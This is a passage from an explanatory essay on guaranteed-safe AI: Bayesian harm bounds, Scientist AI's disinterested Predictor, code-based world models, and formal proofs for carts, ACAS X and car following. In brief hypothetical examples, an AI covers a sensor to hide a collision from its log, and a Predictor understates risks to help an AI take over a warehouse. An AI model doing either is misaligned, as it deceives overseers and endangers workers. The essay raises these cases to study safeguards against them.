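The result assumes that the true theory is among the candidates and has a weight above zero, that the observations are independent draws from one distribution, and that any two theories predict different distributions of observations. Testing only light loads violates the last assumption, because two of the brake theories predict the same results for them. The theorem also doesn't give the amount of data needed, and the rule can fail if engineers use it too early. Suppose "work at any load" gave a 10 per cent chance of failure with 300 kilograms. The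 rule would then pick that theory, since 0.855 × 0.1 is more than 0.143 × 0.5, and report 10 per cent even if the true chance were 50 per cent.

A second result drops the assumption of independent draws, which matters because a learning policy keeps changing the data it collects. It relies on the fact that the true theory's weight has at most a probability *δ* of ever falling below *δ* times its starting value. Engineers can therefore rank the theories by weight and keep each one that holds at least a share *α* of the combined weight of itself and all higher-ranked theories. If *α* is less than *δP*(*T*\*), where *P*(*T*\*) is the true theory's starting weight, then with probability at least 1 − *δ* the true theory always stays on the list. The highest *h* on the list is then an upper bound on the true probability of harm.

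If the true theory started with a weight of 10 per cent and the engineers want 95 per cent confidence, *α* must be below 0.005. The list then keeps "work at any load" and "slip above 200 kg", drops the third theory, and gives a bound of 50 per cent.

The main difficulty is that engineers do not know the starting weight of the true theory, and a theory of a whole warehouse would be very long. If the starting weight halves with each bit of length and the true theory takes 1,000 bits, *α* has to be below 10⁻³⁰². The list would then contain almost any theory that the data had not flatly contradicted, including some in which every action is harmful. If the true theory is not among the candidates, the bound does not apply.

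Bengio and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated slot machine with ten levers. Each lever's average payout depended on how many of its features appeared on a hidden list, which gave 1,024 possible theories. The machine exploded if a payout was too high, so profit conflicted with safety. A guardrail blocked every lever whose estimated risk of explosion exceeded a threshold.

Over 10,000 games, a very small *α* made the guardrail block almost everything, so there were few explosions and little profit. An *α* close to 1 led to frequent explosions. With values in between, the guardrail performed much like one that averaged over the theories, sometimes slightly better and sometimes slightly worse. Even a guardrail that used the true theory allowed many explosions at a threshold of 10 per cent, because 25 pulls at that risk give a 93 per cent chance of at least one. The bound is correct under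 its assumptions, but this experiment gives little reason to prefer it to an average.

Unlike an average, the list can let the guardrail block an AI system's first attempt at tampering, such as covering a sensor to keep a collision out of the log. As long as the sensor works, "harm happened" and "the log recorded harm" fit the data equally well, and a small enough *α* keeps both interpretations on the list. The guardrail can block the tampering if either interpretation counts it as harm.

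### Scientist AI and a predictor with no stake in the outcome

Scientist AI, a design that Bengio and others proposed in 2025, would apply Bayesian reasoning to a vast collection of true-or-false statements in ordinary language, mathematics and code. Its main part, the Predictor, is a neural network that estimates how probable each statement is given the data. The Predictor is supposed to have no goals. Separate code that people can audit would do any planning, and the Predictor would estimate the risk of harm from each planned action.

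Scientist AI's design separates what people write from what is true. Suppose the cart's maintenance log contains the words "brakes inspected, no fault". An ordinary language model trains on those words and learns to produce similar ones. Scientist AI's data would instead record that a technician wrote them on a certain date. The Predictor would treat whether the brakes had a fault as a hidden variable and give it a probability. Another component, the Explainer, would propose further hidden variables, such as "the technician copied yesterday's entry", and people could read these explanations along with the answer.

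Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, examined whether training could produce a dangerous Predictor anyway. A "disinterested" Predictor, in their sense, has no stake in which outcomes its predictions bring about. If training rewarded a network whenever its forecasts came true, the network might learn to forecast traffic jams in both aisle 4 and aisle 5. Managers would respond to the first forecast by sending every cart through aisle 5, which would cause the jam forecast there. The researchers therefore forbid any training signal based on what happens after people use a prediction. Under this rule, developers also could not choose between two saved versions of the network by comparing their errors in use.

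Their main theorem is

*P*(training produces a dangerous Predictor) ≤ *C* × *R*

Here *R* is the largest share of dangerous Predictors among randomly drawn networks at any level of training loss, and *C* is the most that training can multiply that share. If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million.

They argue that *R* is tiny because the harms they consider require many coordinated errors. To help an AI system take over a warehouse, a Predictor would have to understate the risk of dozens of separate actions and stay accurate about nearly everything else. They argue that *C* is small because no training signal favours this pattern of errors.

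Rarity alone is not very reassuring, since networks that predict well are also extremely rare among random ones, yet training finds them. The argument therefore depends mostly on *C*, and the theorem assumes a limit on *C*. Bengio and colleagues reply that a network with hidden goals would either reveal them in its explanations or make prediction errors that training penalises. They concede that a network might hold beliefs it cannot put into words, and that they have only partly solved the problem of getting a system to report its beliefs.

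The paper is unusually clear about what it does not establish:

- It does not show that the data contain enough information to recognise a danger. The guarantee is relative to the beliefs of a perfect Bayesian reasoner with the same data, who may be wrong.
- It does not cover honest mistakes that result from too little data or computing power.
- It does not cover people who misuse the Predictor or write queries designed to fool it.
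- It does not show that an AI agent built around the Predictor is safe, or that several interacting Predictors are.
- It does not provide a method for rewriting ordinary sources as statements, only requirements that such a method must meet.

The brake example shows why these exclusions matter. An honest Predictor trained on the 50 light loads would report a 7 per cent risk for the heavy one. A guardrail that allowed risks of up to 10 per cent would approve the load, and the cart might hit someone. The theorem does not rule this out, because the Predictor worked as its designers intended.

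### Checking the weights against textbook models

Engineers can test a level 2 model by checking whether it gives enough weight to models that scientists already accept. For braking on a flat floor, the textbook stopping distance is *v*²/(2*μg*), where *v* is speed, *μ* measures the grip of the tyres and *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. The engineers would have to add up the weights of all programs that agree with this formula to within, say, 5 per cent, because a learned distribution might spread its weight over thousands of programs that calculate nearly the same distance in different ways.

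The result matters partly because of the harm bound. If engineers count equivalent programs as one theory and the textbook model's weight is at least *α*, that model is always on the guardrail's list, so the guardrail never estimates a lower risk than the textbook model gives. Even if the AI system is wrong about the brakes, it will be at least as cautious as an engineer who uses the textbook model.

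Passing the test does not show whether the rest of the weight is on sensible theories. A failure is also ambiguous, especially for Scientist AI, which would treat a published theory as something a scientist wrote and could give more weight to a rival that fits direct observations better. A low weight might therefore mean that the system has found a better theory, though a fault in the learning is more likely. The test is least useful where scientists have no good model to compare with, such as for how workers behave around a new machine. Dalrymple and colleagues do not specify how much weight is enough, and nobody seems to have published a trial of the test.

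### World models written as code

Level 3 requires experts to check everything, so the model must be in a form they can read. Language models can now write such models as ordinary programs. In an early system, WorldCoder (2024), a language model writes Python functions that calculate the next state and the reward from the current state and an action. WorldCoder runs these programs on recorded observations, keeps the candidates in a tree, and has the language model improve one of them, favouring programs that fit well or have had few revisions. The result is a simulator that runs without the language model. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) contrasts this approach with methods in which a language model simulates the world itself.

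Such a program works as a causal model because an engineer can set a variable and run the program again. If the cart's program has a line for load, the engineer can change 200 to 300 to see what the model predicts for the heavier load, then read the lines that follow to see why. According to *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), the practical advantages of code are that it is exactly repeatable and that people can inspect and verify the model separately from the language model that wrote it.

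In *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind applied the method to ten games, four of which they invented so that no language model could have seen the rules before. Their system works as follows:

1. It plays five games with random moves and records them.
2. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reads the rules and the records and writes a program that lists the legal moves and calculates the result of each.
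3. The system turns every recorded move into a test of the program.
4. When a test fails, the language model receives the error message and revises the program. This continues until every test passes or the budget runs out.
5. A search program chooses moves by trying them out in the finished model.

This system matched or beat Gemini 2.5 Pro, which chose its moves without the system's help, in nine of the ten games. It wrote correct models of all five games in which players can see everything. For a simple form of poker, it needed about four calls to the language model. For gin rummy, which has a complicated scoring procedure, it used all 500 calls and still got about a quarter of new moves wrong.

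The system had more trouble with games that hide information, where it also had to write programs that work out what a player cannot see, such as an opponent's cards. When the records left out all hidden information, the program for a bargaining game passed all its own tests but only 67 per cent of new ones. A cart has the same problem when workers are hidden behind shelves.

One large program is also hard to write for a complicated environment. Piriyakulkij, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *PoE-World*, had a language model write hundreds of small programs instead, each covering one regularity in a video game, such as "if the player touches a skull, the player dies". The system combines their predictions for the next observation *o* by multiplication:

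*p*(*o*) ∝ *p*₁(*o*)^θ₁ × *p*₂(*o*)^θ₂ × …

Each θ is a weight that the system fits to the recorded play. The system deletes programs with low weights, which have little influence. As new observations arrive, it writes more programs and refits the weights.

They tried this on two Atari games, starting from a demonstration of less than a minute for each. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, where a player must climb ladders and avoid skulls to reach a key, only the agent that used this model got the key. WorldCoder's agent never did, nor did a standard learning algorithm after 20 million steps. In *Pong*, the standard algorithm eventually did much better than the agent that used this model. The system also needed a separate program to find the objects on the screen, and the researchers had to repair that program by hand for each game.

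An expert can read any one of these small programs in a few seconds. But the finished model can be more than 4,000 lines long, and its predictions depend on how the programs and their weights combine. An auditor who approved every program separately would still have to check the combination.

### What a program can omit and still pass

A program that passes all its tests may lack a rule that the tests never triggered. Aguilar Martín (2026), in *When a Verified World Model Still Loses*, studied a small war game with a rule that decides the winner when time runs out. The rule decided 2.5 per cent of random games but about half of games between competent players. A model without the rule could pass every test on random games, and it was right about more than 98 per cent of the states that came up in competent play. But a player that relied on this model won 40 per cent of its games, compared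 with 50 per cent for an equal player with the correct rules.

The formula for the expected harm is

danger = cost of the missing rule × (1 − *r*)ᴺ

where *r* is the chance that a random game triggers the rule and *N* is the number of games in the test. The last term is the probability of a clean run from the 3/*N* calculation. With *r* at 2.5 per cent, 20 test games miss the rule 60 per cent of the time and 100 games miss it 8 per cent of the time. A rule that mattered once in 100,000 random games would almost always escape.

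The language models translated written rules into code correctly, but they did not infer the missing rule, even when Aguilar Martín gave them recorded moves that showed its effect. He built another game so that a faulty model would pass 2,000 random games. Replacing one of those games with one played by a competent player exposed the fault. This is another reason to test the cart's model on routes that its planner picks.

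Readable code offers another defence, because a reader could notice that no line decides the winner when time runs out, but only if they already know the game has a rule for this.

### Using a proof to find a faulty rule

*Algebraic World Model* (Pan, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI system that proves theorems about a model it has learned. The system explores a game whose rules and goal it has to discover. It writes each guess about the rules as a small Python program that can check any recorded move. If a recorded move contradicts a guess, the system must revise or withdraw that guess before it continues playing. It then merges overlapping rules and translates the model into Lean, a programming language in which a small core program checks every step of a proof.

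Merging can make a model simpler and more accurate. In one game, the original guesses accepted only about 70 per cent of valid moves on new screens, partly because they deducted energy for bumping into a wall only on the two levels where the system had seen it happen. The merged rule deducted it on every level, and the revised model accepted more than 99 per cent of valid moves.

The researchers then made two levels of a puzzle game impossible. In the game, a block spends energy to move and cast spells on its way to an exit. An exhaustive search showed that winning takes at least 19 units of energy on one level and 36 on the other, so they gave the player 18 and 35. A player can't learn that such a level is impossible just by failing it repeatedly, because a proof has to rule out every possible sequence of moves.

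The system proves this by giving every state *w* a number *V*(*w*) that is never more than the remaining cost of winning. For every legal move from *w* to *w′*,

*V*(*w*) ≤ cost of the move + *V*(*w′*)

and *V* is zero or less once the block has won. Adding up these inequalities along any winning route shows that the whole route costs at least *V* of the starting state. If that number is 19 and the budget is 18, nobody can win.

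The system produced a valid proof in all six runs. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, two leading AI models given ordinary coding tools but not this method, produced none in twelve runs. But two of the six proofs gave the wrong minimum cost, because the learned rules left out moves that the real game allows. In one case, the rules didn't let the block collect fuel by growing over it. After the researchers told the system only that a lower-cost win existed, it found the faulty rule in both cases and proved the correct minimum.

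To see whether a proof helps locate such errors, the researchers put one wrong rule into a correct model and proved impossibility under the faulty version. Claude Opus 5.5 then had to find a move in the real game that contradicted the model. It always had the model and the proof. In some runs it also received a list of the rules the proof used, and in others they named the faulty rule.

| Information given | Runs that found a contradiction, easier level | Runs that found a contradiction, harder level |
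|---|---|---|
| Model and proof | 16 of 42 | 1 of 21 |
| Also the list of rules used in the proof | 29 of 42 | 3 of 21 |
| Also the name of the faulty rule | 30 of 42 | 5 of 21 |

On the easier level, the list helped Claude almost as much as knowing which rule was wrong. On the harder level, most runs failed even when Claude knew this, because it still had to reach a situation where the rule mattered. In another 42 runs on the harder level, the list gave a similarly small gain, raising successes from 5 to 8. No runs tested the effect of the proof separately, since Claude had it in all of them.

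Pan and colleagues also checked whether the six final proofs held for the real game, and five did after some additions. The sixth had given the correct minimum of 19 from the start, but its model let the block collect fuel where the game does not and missed a refund elsewhere. Because the answer was correct, comparing it with the true minimum would not have revealed these errors.

These checks were possible because the researchers had the game's own program and could generate every relevant state, more than 900,000 on the easier level. The games were also deterministic and gave immediate feedback. A warehouse has no such program to compare a model against, so engineers would have to test the listed rules one at a time. The list would give them a starting point, but it would not show which rules were missing.

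### Can a model of people be readable and accurate?

Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both readable and highly accurate. They suggest that there may be a fundamental trade-off between the two in such cases, because people are very complex and a program that predicted them well in every situation would amount to a generally intelligent AI. Their position paper gives no measurements to support this. The argument is much more convincing for human behaviour as a whole than for particular quantities such as walking speed, which is easy to measure and describe.

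They reply to their own objection by proposing nondeterminism. For example, a model of a warehouse worker might specify only that the worker can move in any direction at up to 2 metres per second. Anyone can read that, and it is sound if nobody runs. Suppose the cart travels at speed *v*, takes *t* seconds to react and then slows by *b* metres per second every second, and the worker moves at up to *u*. The cart can always stop before contact if the distance between them is more than

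*vt* + *v*²/(2*b*) + *u*(*t* + *v*/*b*)

The first two terms are how far the cart travels before it stops, and the last is how far the worker can travel in the same time. With *v*, *b* and *u* all at 2 and *t* at half a second, the distance is 5 metres. At half the cart's speed, it is 2.75 metres.

This proof doesn't depend on why workers move, but it makes the cart cautious. If a worker might be less than 1 metre away behind a shelf, the formula doesn't allow the cart to move at all, because the worker could cover that metre before the cart reacted. The proof also assumes that workers move no faster than 2 metres per second, and a worker in a hurry might exceed that. A limit of 13 metres per second, faster than any sprinter has run, would be safe to assume but would require a distance of 21.5 metres. The engineers will probably choose a lower limit, ban running and monitor whether people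 obey.

Nondeterminism is far less useful when harm depends on what people decide. Suppose an AI system gives medical advice, and the model allows any response a reader is capable of. A reader could misread any sentence and take a fatal dose, so the verifier would have to reject every answer, as at level 5.

Engineers can shrink the set of human behaviours a model allows by adding assumptions, for example that a nurse notices a wrong dose at least 95 per cent of the time. The formal definition of a world model allows such ranges of probability. But the guarantee then depends on whether the figure is right for tired nurses on a night shift, and whether it stays right once nurses grow used to relying on the system. Experts can still read the model and dispute the figure. Engineers can leave human behaviour nondeterministic, and so avoid predicting it, wherever physical limits on speed and reach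 are enough to prevent harm. Elsewhere, they need to know something about how people behave.

### Why ARIA changed its programme

Safeguarded AI, Dalrymple's programme at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), planned to train specialised AI systems to help build models and proofs. ARIA (2025) invited bids for a single £18 million grant to do this, with a deadline of 1 October. It cancelled the competition in November. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that every leading AI model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. He thought ARIA would probably have rejected all the bids, because commercial models would soon have most of the necessary skills.

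The agency then dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems and made cybersecurity the main application. According to the programme's web page, it did so because cybersecurity needs guaranteed tools most urgently and because the agency no longer believes developers might keep high-risk AI from becoming openly available. Dalrymple had already proposed, as a first demonstration, a formally verified firewall for the internet connections of power grids and water systems. Software is also easier to model than a warehouse because its behaviour follows from written instructions.

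In the original plan, Dalrymple also hoped to build agreement that powerful AI systems should act only through a "gatekeeper", which would check their outputs against a model and a specification. In her May 2026 plan, Ammann considers timely international agreement less likely and aims instead to make society more resilient.

Some of the work on software tools is about how people audit what AI systems produce. Ammann expects AI agents to write most of the models and proofs. She writes that as this work grows, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". Proof checkers cannot verify that the cart's model has the right limit on walking speed, so people have to judge that, and faster AI does not speed up their judgment.

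In one of her examples, an AI model rebuilt a 16,000-line program for biologists without help, a job that would have taken human engineers an estimated 2 to 17 weeks. An expert who can carefully review 200 lines an hour would need 80 hours to read a world model of that length once, and the AI could have written several new versions by then. The programme is therefore funding tools that show reviewers unusual cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions, so that they can focus on the lines that matter. The list of rules that helped Claude find errors is a simple tool of this kind, but nobody has yet shown that it helps human experts as much.

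## Models built by hand from physical laws

A world model can be as short as eight lines, as in a well-known proof about aircraft safety. Engineers can write a model this short when a few laws of motion cover everything that matters to the specification, as they do for a braking cart or two aircraft flying straight. They write down the laws, add the decisions a controller may make, and prove that no sequence of those decisions ends in a collision.

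### Motion and decisions in one model

Suppose the warehouse cart is driving straight towards a shelf. Its position *x* and speed *v* change smoothly, but its computer makes separate decisions, one after another. A hybrid model combines the two. For the cart, it repeats these steps any number of times:

1. The computer picks an acceleration *a*. It may always brake, which slows the cart by *b* metres per second every second. If a condition *C* holds, it may instead pick any acceleration from −*b* up to *A*, the most the motor can deliver.
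2. The cart moves according to the equations *x*′ = *v* and *v*′ = *a*, where the dash means "rate of change", for any time up to *T* seconds. If it comes to a stop, it stays there until the next decision.

The model does not fix which acceleration the computer picks or how long each round lasts. Because of this nondeterminism, a proof has to cover every combination. The computer could run a neural network that nobody understands, as long as simpler code enforces *C*.

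To prove that the cart never hits the shelf, engineers look for an invariant, a condition that stays true however long the cart runs. The obvious candidate is that the cart has not yet reached the shelf, or *x* ≤ *m*, where *m* is the shelf's position. But this is also true of a cart doing 2 metres per second with 10 centimetres to go, which is about to crash. A better candidate is that the cart could still stop in time:

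*x* + *v*²/(2*b*) ≤ *m*

The second term is the cart's braking distance. The proof then has three parts:

- The condition holds at the start, because the cart is standing still in front of the shelf.
- The condition rules out a crash, because the braking distance is never negative, so *x* cannot be more than *m*.
- Every allowed motion preserves the condition. The left side changes at the rate *v*(1 + *a*/*b*), which is zero when the cart brakes at *b*. When the cart does anything else the left side may grow, so *C* has to make sure in advance that it cannot grow too much before the next decision.

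The worst the computer can do is accelerate at *A* for the full *T* seconds. Putting the resulting position and speed into the invariant gives the condition *C*:

*x* + *vT* + *AT*²/2 + (*v* + *AT*)²/(2*b*) ≤ *m*

With *b* at 2, *A* at 1 and *T* at half a second, a cart travelling at 1 metre per second may speed up only if the shelf is at least 1.19 metres away, and has to brake if the shelf is closer.

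Engineers write such models in a language called differential dynamic logic, and a program called KeYmaera X checks every step of the proof but does not check the equations of motion. The cart's model assumes that the shelf does not move, that the computer has exact values for *x* and *v*, and that the brakes always deliver *b*. If a wet floor halves *b*, the cart could hit the shelf without contradicting the proof. But a technician who reads the model can see that the proof depends on *b* and can then measure *b*.

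### Checking an aircraft collision-avoidance system

Large passenger aircraft carry a system called TCAS, which tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. The US Federal Aviation Administration developed it after a series of mid-air collisions, and later began work on its replacement, ACAS X, which chooses its advice from a very large table of scores. A computer filled in the table by working out which advice would make near misses rare without disturbing pilots too often, so nobody can tell by reading it whether the advice is always safe.

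Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015), in *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, wrote their own hybrid model of an encounter and compared the table with it. They counted a near miss as two aircraft coming within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. Their model made these assumptions:

- The other aircraft flies in a straight line at constant speed, and any climb or descent is steady.
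- The aircraft with ACAS X does not turn or change its horizontal speed.
- Its pilot starts to obey within five seconds, changing the rate of climb with an acceleration of at least a quarter of gravity. For advice that strengthens an earlier instruction, the figures are three seconds and a third of gravity.
- Before obeying, the pilot may accelerate up or down at as much as a third of gravity.
- ACAS X knows both aircraft's positions and speeds exactly.

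The researchers used these assumptions to calculate a safe region for each piece of advice, meaning the positions and speeds from which a pilot who follows it cannot have a near miss. For example, a pilot in level flight who immediately obeys an instruction to climb at 1,500 feet per minute gains 100 feet in about 5.6 seconds. If another aircraft is approaching head-on at the same height, and the gap is closing at 800 feet per second, the advice is safe only if the two aircraft start more than about 4,940 feet apart. If the pilot takes five seconds to respond, and could descend faster and faster during that time, the required distance grows to about 24,300 feet.

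Jeannin and colleagues proved in KeYmaera that no near miss ever happens if the encounter starts in the safe region for the current advice and is in the safe region for each new piece of advice when it is given. The proof has no time limit, and it holds for any pilot delay or acceleration because these appear in it as symbols. Engineers can compare the same safe regions with each new version of the table, whereas test evidence has to be collected again after every software update.

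They then checked the advice at 648,591,384,375 points in the table. Assuming a three-second delay, the advice fell outside its safe region at about 15 billion of these points, or 2.3 per cent, even though some other advice would have been safe. The remaining 97.7 per cent cannot all be counted as safe, because they include points from which no available advice met the conditions.

A later paper by Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (2016), makes it possible to separate the two. They examined about 196 billion points at which no earlier advice was in force. With the same delay, they again found about 15 billion counterexamples, and another 11.6 billion points from which no advice was provably safe. The proof covers the table's advice at the remaining points, about 86 per cent of the total.

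In one counterexample, an aircraft is climbing at 3,000 feet per minute while another, 1,200 feet above it and 4,000 feet away, is descending at the same rate. If both carried on, they would be about 1,000 feet apart vertically when they passed. ACAS X instead tells the first pilot not to climb. The pilot levels off, the other aircraft keeps descending, and about 20 seconds later they pass within 67 feet vertically. Jeannin and colleagues traced the problem mainly to poor estimates of when the aircraft would meet, and the developers began improving those estimates. The developers had also found this kind of behaviour in their own simulations.

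Most of the 15 billion counterexamples are less alarming, because ACAS X often starts with mild advice and corrects it later, while the first model assumed that a pilot might follow the same advice forever. When Jeannin and colleagues allowed for one later correction, between 32 million and 899 million counterexamples remained, at most 0.14 per cent of the table. Both counts assume a five-second delay. The 28-fold difference comes from assumptions about how hard the pilot might accelerate up or down before obeying, from almost nothing to half of gravity, and how far the pilot might exceed the required acceleration afterwards, from nothing to a quarter of gravity.

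In one remaining case, two aircraft are descending 300 feet apart and closing slowly. ACAS X on the lower aircraft instructs its pilot to keep descending. By the time the pilot could respond to a corrected instruction, even the strongest climb or descent would not reliably avoid a near miss. An initial instruction to climb would have prevented one.

Jeannin and colleagues call the comparison a thorough test of the table and do not claim to have verified the table. In flight, ACAS X blends the scores of neighbouring points, which can lead it to give advice that it would not give at any of those points. The comparison also left out the adjustments that ACAS X makes near the ground or when both aircraft carry the system. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021) later relaxed the assumption that the other aircraft flies straight, by treating the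 two pilots as players who decide independently.

### A safe distance between cars

A car following another car needs a version of the cart's condition for an obstacle that, unlike the shelf, moves and may brake without warning. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) includes such a rule in a set called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. All three researchers worked at Mobileye, a company that makes driver-assistance systems.

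"On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars" aims for a driverless car that never causes a collision. It takes this standard from the legal duty of care, under which drivers may make reasonable assumptions about each other. The paper does not try to prove that the car will never be in a collision, which would be possible only if the car stayed off the road. A car in the middle lane of a busy motorway, with others in front, behind and on both sides, cannot stop one of them from swerving into it.

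For two cars in one lane, with the rear car travelling at *v*ᵣ and the front car at *v*₁, the minimum safe gap is

*d* = *v*ᵣ*ρ* + *Aρ*²/2 + (*v*ᵣ + *Aρ*)²/(2*b*) − *v*₁²/(2*B*)

or zero if this comes out negative. The figures in the table are for two cars at 30 metres per second, about 67 miles per hour, with illustrative values of 1 second for *ρ* and 3, 4 and 8 metres per second every second for *A*, *b* and *B*.

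| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| *v*ᵣ*ρ* | How far the rear car travels at its current speed during its response time, *ρ* | 30 m |
| *Aρ*²/2 | How much further it goes if it is accelerating at its maximum, *A*, during that time | 1.5 m |
| (*v*ᵣ + *Aρ*)²/(2*b*) | How far it then travels while braking at *b*, the least braking it promises | 136.1 m |
| *v*₁²/(2*B*) | How far the front car travels while braking at *B*, the hardest braking the rule allows for; subtracted | 56.3 m |
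| *d* | Minimum safe gap | 111.4 m |

When the gap falls below *d*, the rear car has *ρ* seconds to respond and must then brake at *b* or harder until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the logic behind the rules, treats each rule as a condition to maintain and a response for when that condition fails. It notes that no real car could carry out the response if the rule allowed no response time.

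The form of each term comes from physics, since a car that slows steadily from speed *v* at a rate *b* always travels *v*²/(2*b*) before it stops. The values of *ρ*, *A* and *b* describe the rear car, so its manufacturer can measure them and program the car to respect them, though ice will reduce how hard it can brake. But *B* is an assumption about how hard another car can brake and how hard its driver will brake. If the front car brakes at 10 m/s² instead of 8, it stops 11 metres sooner, and a rear car that started at exactly the safe gap may hit it. The rule also does not cover a front car that runs into a lorry, which stops it in less distance than any braking would.

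A larger *B* makes the assumption safer but slows the driving. If *B* is infinite, the rear car has to treat every car ahead as if it had already stopped, which requires a gap of 168 metres in the example. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues think this would make normal traffic impossible, and want regulators to set reasonable values. Even the 111-metre gap is nearly twice the gap a driver leaves under the usual two-second rule. In 2022 the engineering association IEEE published IEEE 2846, a standard that lists the kinds of assumption about other road users that such models should consider but does not set their values.

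Strauss and Mitsch (2023), in *Slow Down, Move Over*, checked the rule in KeYmaera X. Their invariant is the cart's with a moving shelf. The point where the rear car could stop must never be beyond the point where the front car could stop:

*x*ᵣ + *v*ᵣ²/(2*b*) ≤ *x*₁ + *v*₁²/(2*B*)

They also proved that *d* is the smallest gap that works, because with any shorter gap, some behaviour that the model allows would end in a collision. Shortening the gap would therefore require changing the four chosen values or dropping the requirement to cover the worst case.

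Strauss and Mitsch proved the matching rule for two cars driving towards each other, but not the rule for cars side by side. A car has to stop before it can reverse, which separates the lengthwise cases, but it can drift left and then right without stopping. They left out tyre friction because including it would leave the equations of motion without a simple solution and make the proof much harder. Other researchers have extended the rule to slopes and changing road conditions and tried out values for it on German motorways. According to Strauss and Mitsch, Mobileye has used the rule as the basis of its self-driving car.

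The formula also needs measurements of the front car's distance and speed. Computer scientists Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby favour surrounding an AI system with simpler guards whose behaviour engineers understand, including limits calculated from physics. But in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024), they point out that a guard for a self-driving car usually needs machine learning to see the other traffic. If the camera software misses a motorcycle, the car will keep a safe distance from whatever is in front of the motorcycle, not from the motorcycle itself.

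### When the controller is a neural network

The proofs so far cover any controller that respects a limit. Engineers may also want to know whether a particular neural network is safe without that limit. The question came up for ACAS X because its table takes up a lot of memory. According to *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (2021), a network trained to imitate the table needs about a thousandth of the storage and performs about as well in simulation.

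The usual way to check such a network is to calculate everywhere the system could go. A program starts with a range of positions and speeds, bounds the network's possible outputs for them, and uses the equations of motion to calculate a range that contains every possible next state. It repeats this for each decision. If none of the ranges includes an unsafe state, the program has a proof of safety. But each range has to be a little too large to make sure it includes every possible state, and the excess builds up from step to step.

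Teams that write these programs compare them every year on a shared set of problems. In the 2026 round, which Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, describe, four programs attempted 12 problems. The largest had 12 state variables. The time covered ranged from under a second to 40 seconds, and no network had more than a thousand neurons. These are some of the results:

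| Problem | State variables | Time covered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a safe distance from a braking car | 6 | 5 s | All four programs proved it, each in under 4 seconds |
| Fly a quadrotor to a set height | 12 | 5 s | Two programs proved it, one in 33 seconds and one in 58 minutes |
| Keep a simple aircraft model within limits | 12 | 2 s | Three programs showed that the network fails |
| Balance a pole on a moving cart | 4 | 10 s | One program proved it, but only for a smaller range of starting states |
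| Keep a docking spacecraft below a speed limit | 4 | 40 s | Nobody proved or disproved it |

The number of variables is a poor guide to how hard a system is to verify. The spacecraft has only four variables and simple equations of motion, but its speed limit depends on its distance from the target in a way that the programs handle badly. The ranges they computed grew until they were useless, even though every simulated run looked safe. A network's training also affects how long verification takes. One program took nearly seven minutes to verify a network that steers a robot around an obstacle, but about two seconds to verify another network for the same task that had been trained to cope with uncertain inputs.

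Small changes to the model could reverse a result. Three programs proved that a network updating its output 20 times a second would swing a pendulum into position. The fourth program could only model a network that reacts continuously, and the same network failed in that model. In a problem based on ACAS X, with an aircraft initially descending at 22.5 feet per second, the network's advice was safe if the pilot always responded with middling acceleration, but unsafe if the pilot always responded in the worst way allowed.

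The results were almost the same as in 2025, although one program had become much faster. Progress on these problems has been slower than in AI, and the networks are tiny compared with those that run chatbots.

The first problem in the table closely resembles the one that Strauss and Mitsch solved, but the proofs differ greatly in scope. The programs' proofs cover five seconds of one braking manoeuvre, with the rear car starting at between 30 and 30.2 metres per second. Strauss and Mitsch's invariant applies at every speed for as long as the cars keep driving, but it doesn't establish that a particular network is safe unless someone shows that the network respects the safe gap.

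*Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) combines the two approaches. It takes limits that people have already proved safe for unlimited time and checks whether a network's outputs always stay inside them. The program no longer has to follow the motion step by step, so the excess doesn't build up. The researchers applied this to a collision-avoidance network and proved its advice safe in some situations, such as when the previous instruction had been "do not climb". That check took about 20 minutes. They also found that after telling a pilot to climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more, the network could dangerously order a descent at the same rate.

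### The work of building a model, and how far it reaches

A short model can still take a lot of work to prove. The ACAS X proofs involved 18 variables, too many for the standard algorithm to handle unaided, and Jeannin and colleagues spent most of their effort simplifying the arithmetic by hand. They also needed two descriptions of each safe region. The first, "no near miss at any future moment", is easier to use in a proof. The second is a list of explicit inequalities that a computer can check quickly at billions of points. They originally proved the explicit version directly, which was much harder than proving the first version and then showing the two were equivalent.

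Later work can reuse such proofs. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026), which studies how to change a model without redoing its proof from scratch, used the existing theorem to prove the explicit version safe with little extra effort. Even if AI agents take over most of this work, as Ammann expects, someone will still have to decide whether it is acceptable to assume that aircraft fly straight.

The models are short partly because they leave things out. An engineer who adds a turn, a second aircraft or a slippery road usually needs a new invariant, and no law of motion predicts when a pilot will ignore an instruction. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that hand-built models of people, economies or ecosystems may not be accurate enough. Bloomfield and Rushby go further and call proposals for guaranteed safe AI speculative, because they think nobody yet understands AI systems well enough to prevent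 their faults by design.

Within a narrow setting, though, Dalrymple and colleagues think writing a model by hand probably gives people the best understanding of its assumptions and where it applies. They place such models at level 4 or 5. That seems too high for the models of the cart, the aircraft and the cars, because their proofs do not start from fundamental physics. The car proofs in KeYmaera X start from the assumption that a braking car slows at a steady rate, *b*, but real brakes fade as they heat up, and tyre grip varies along the road. Experts can read these models in full and judge whether *b* is low enough to allow for these variations, so the models are good examples of level 3.

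## Proving a model from fundamental physics

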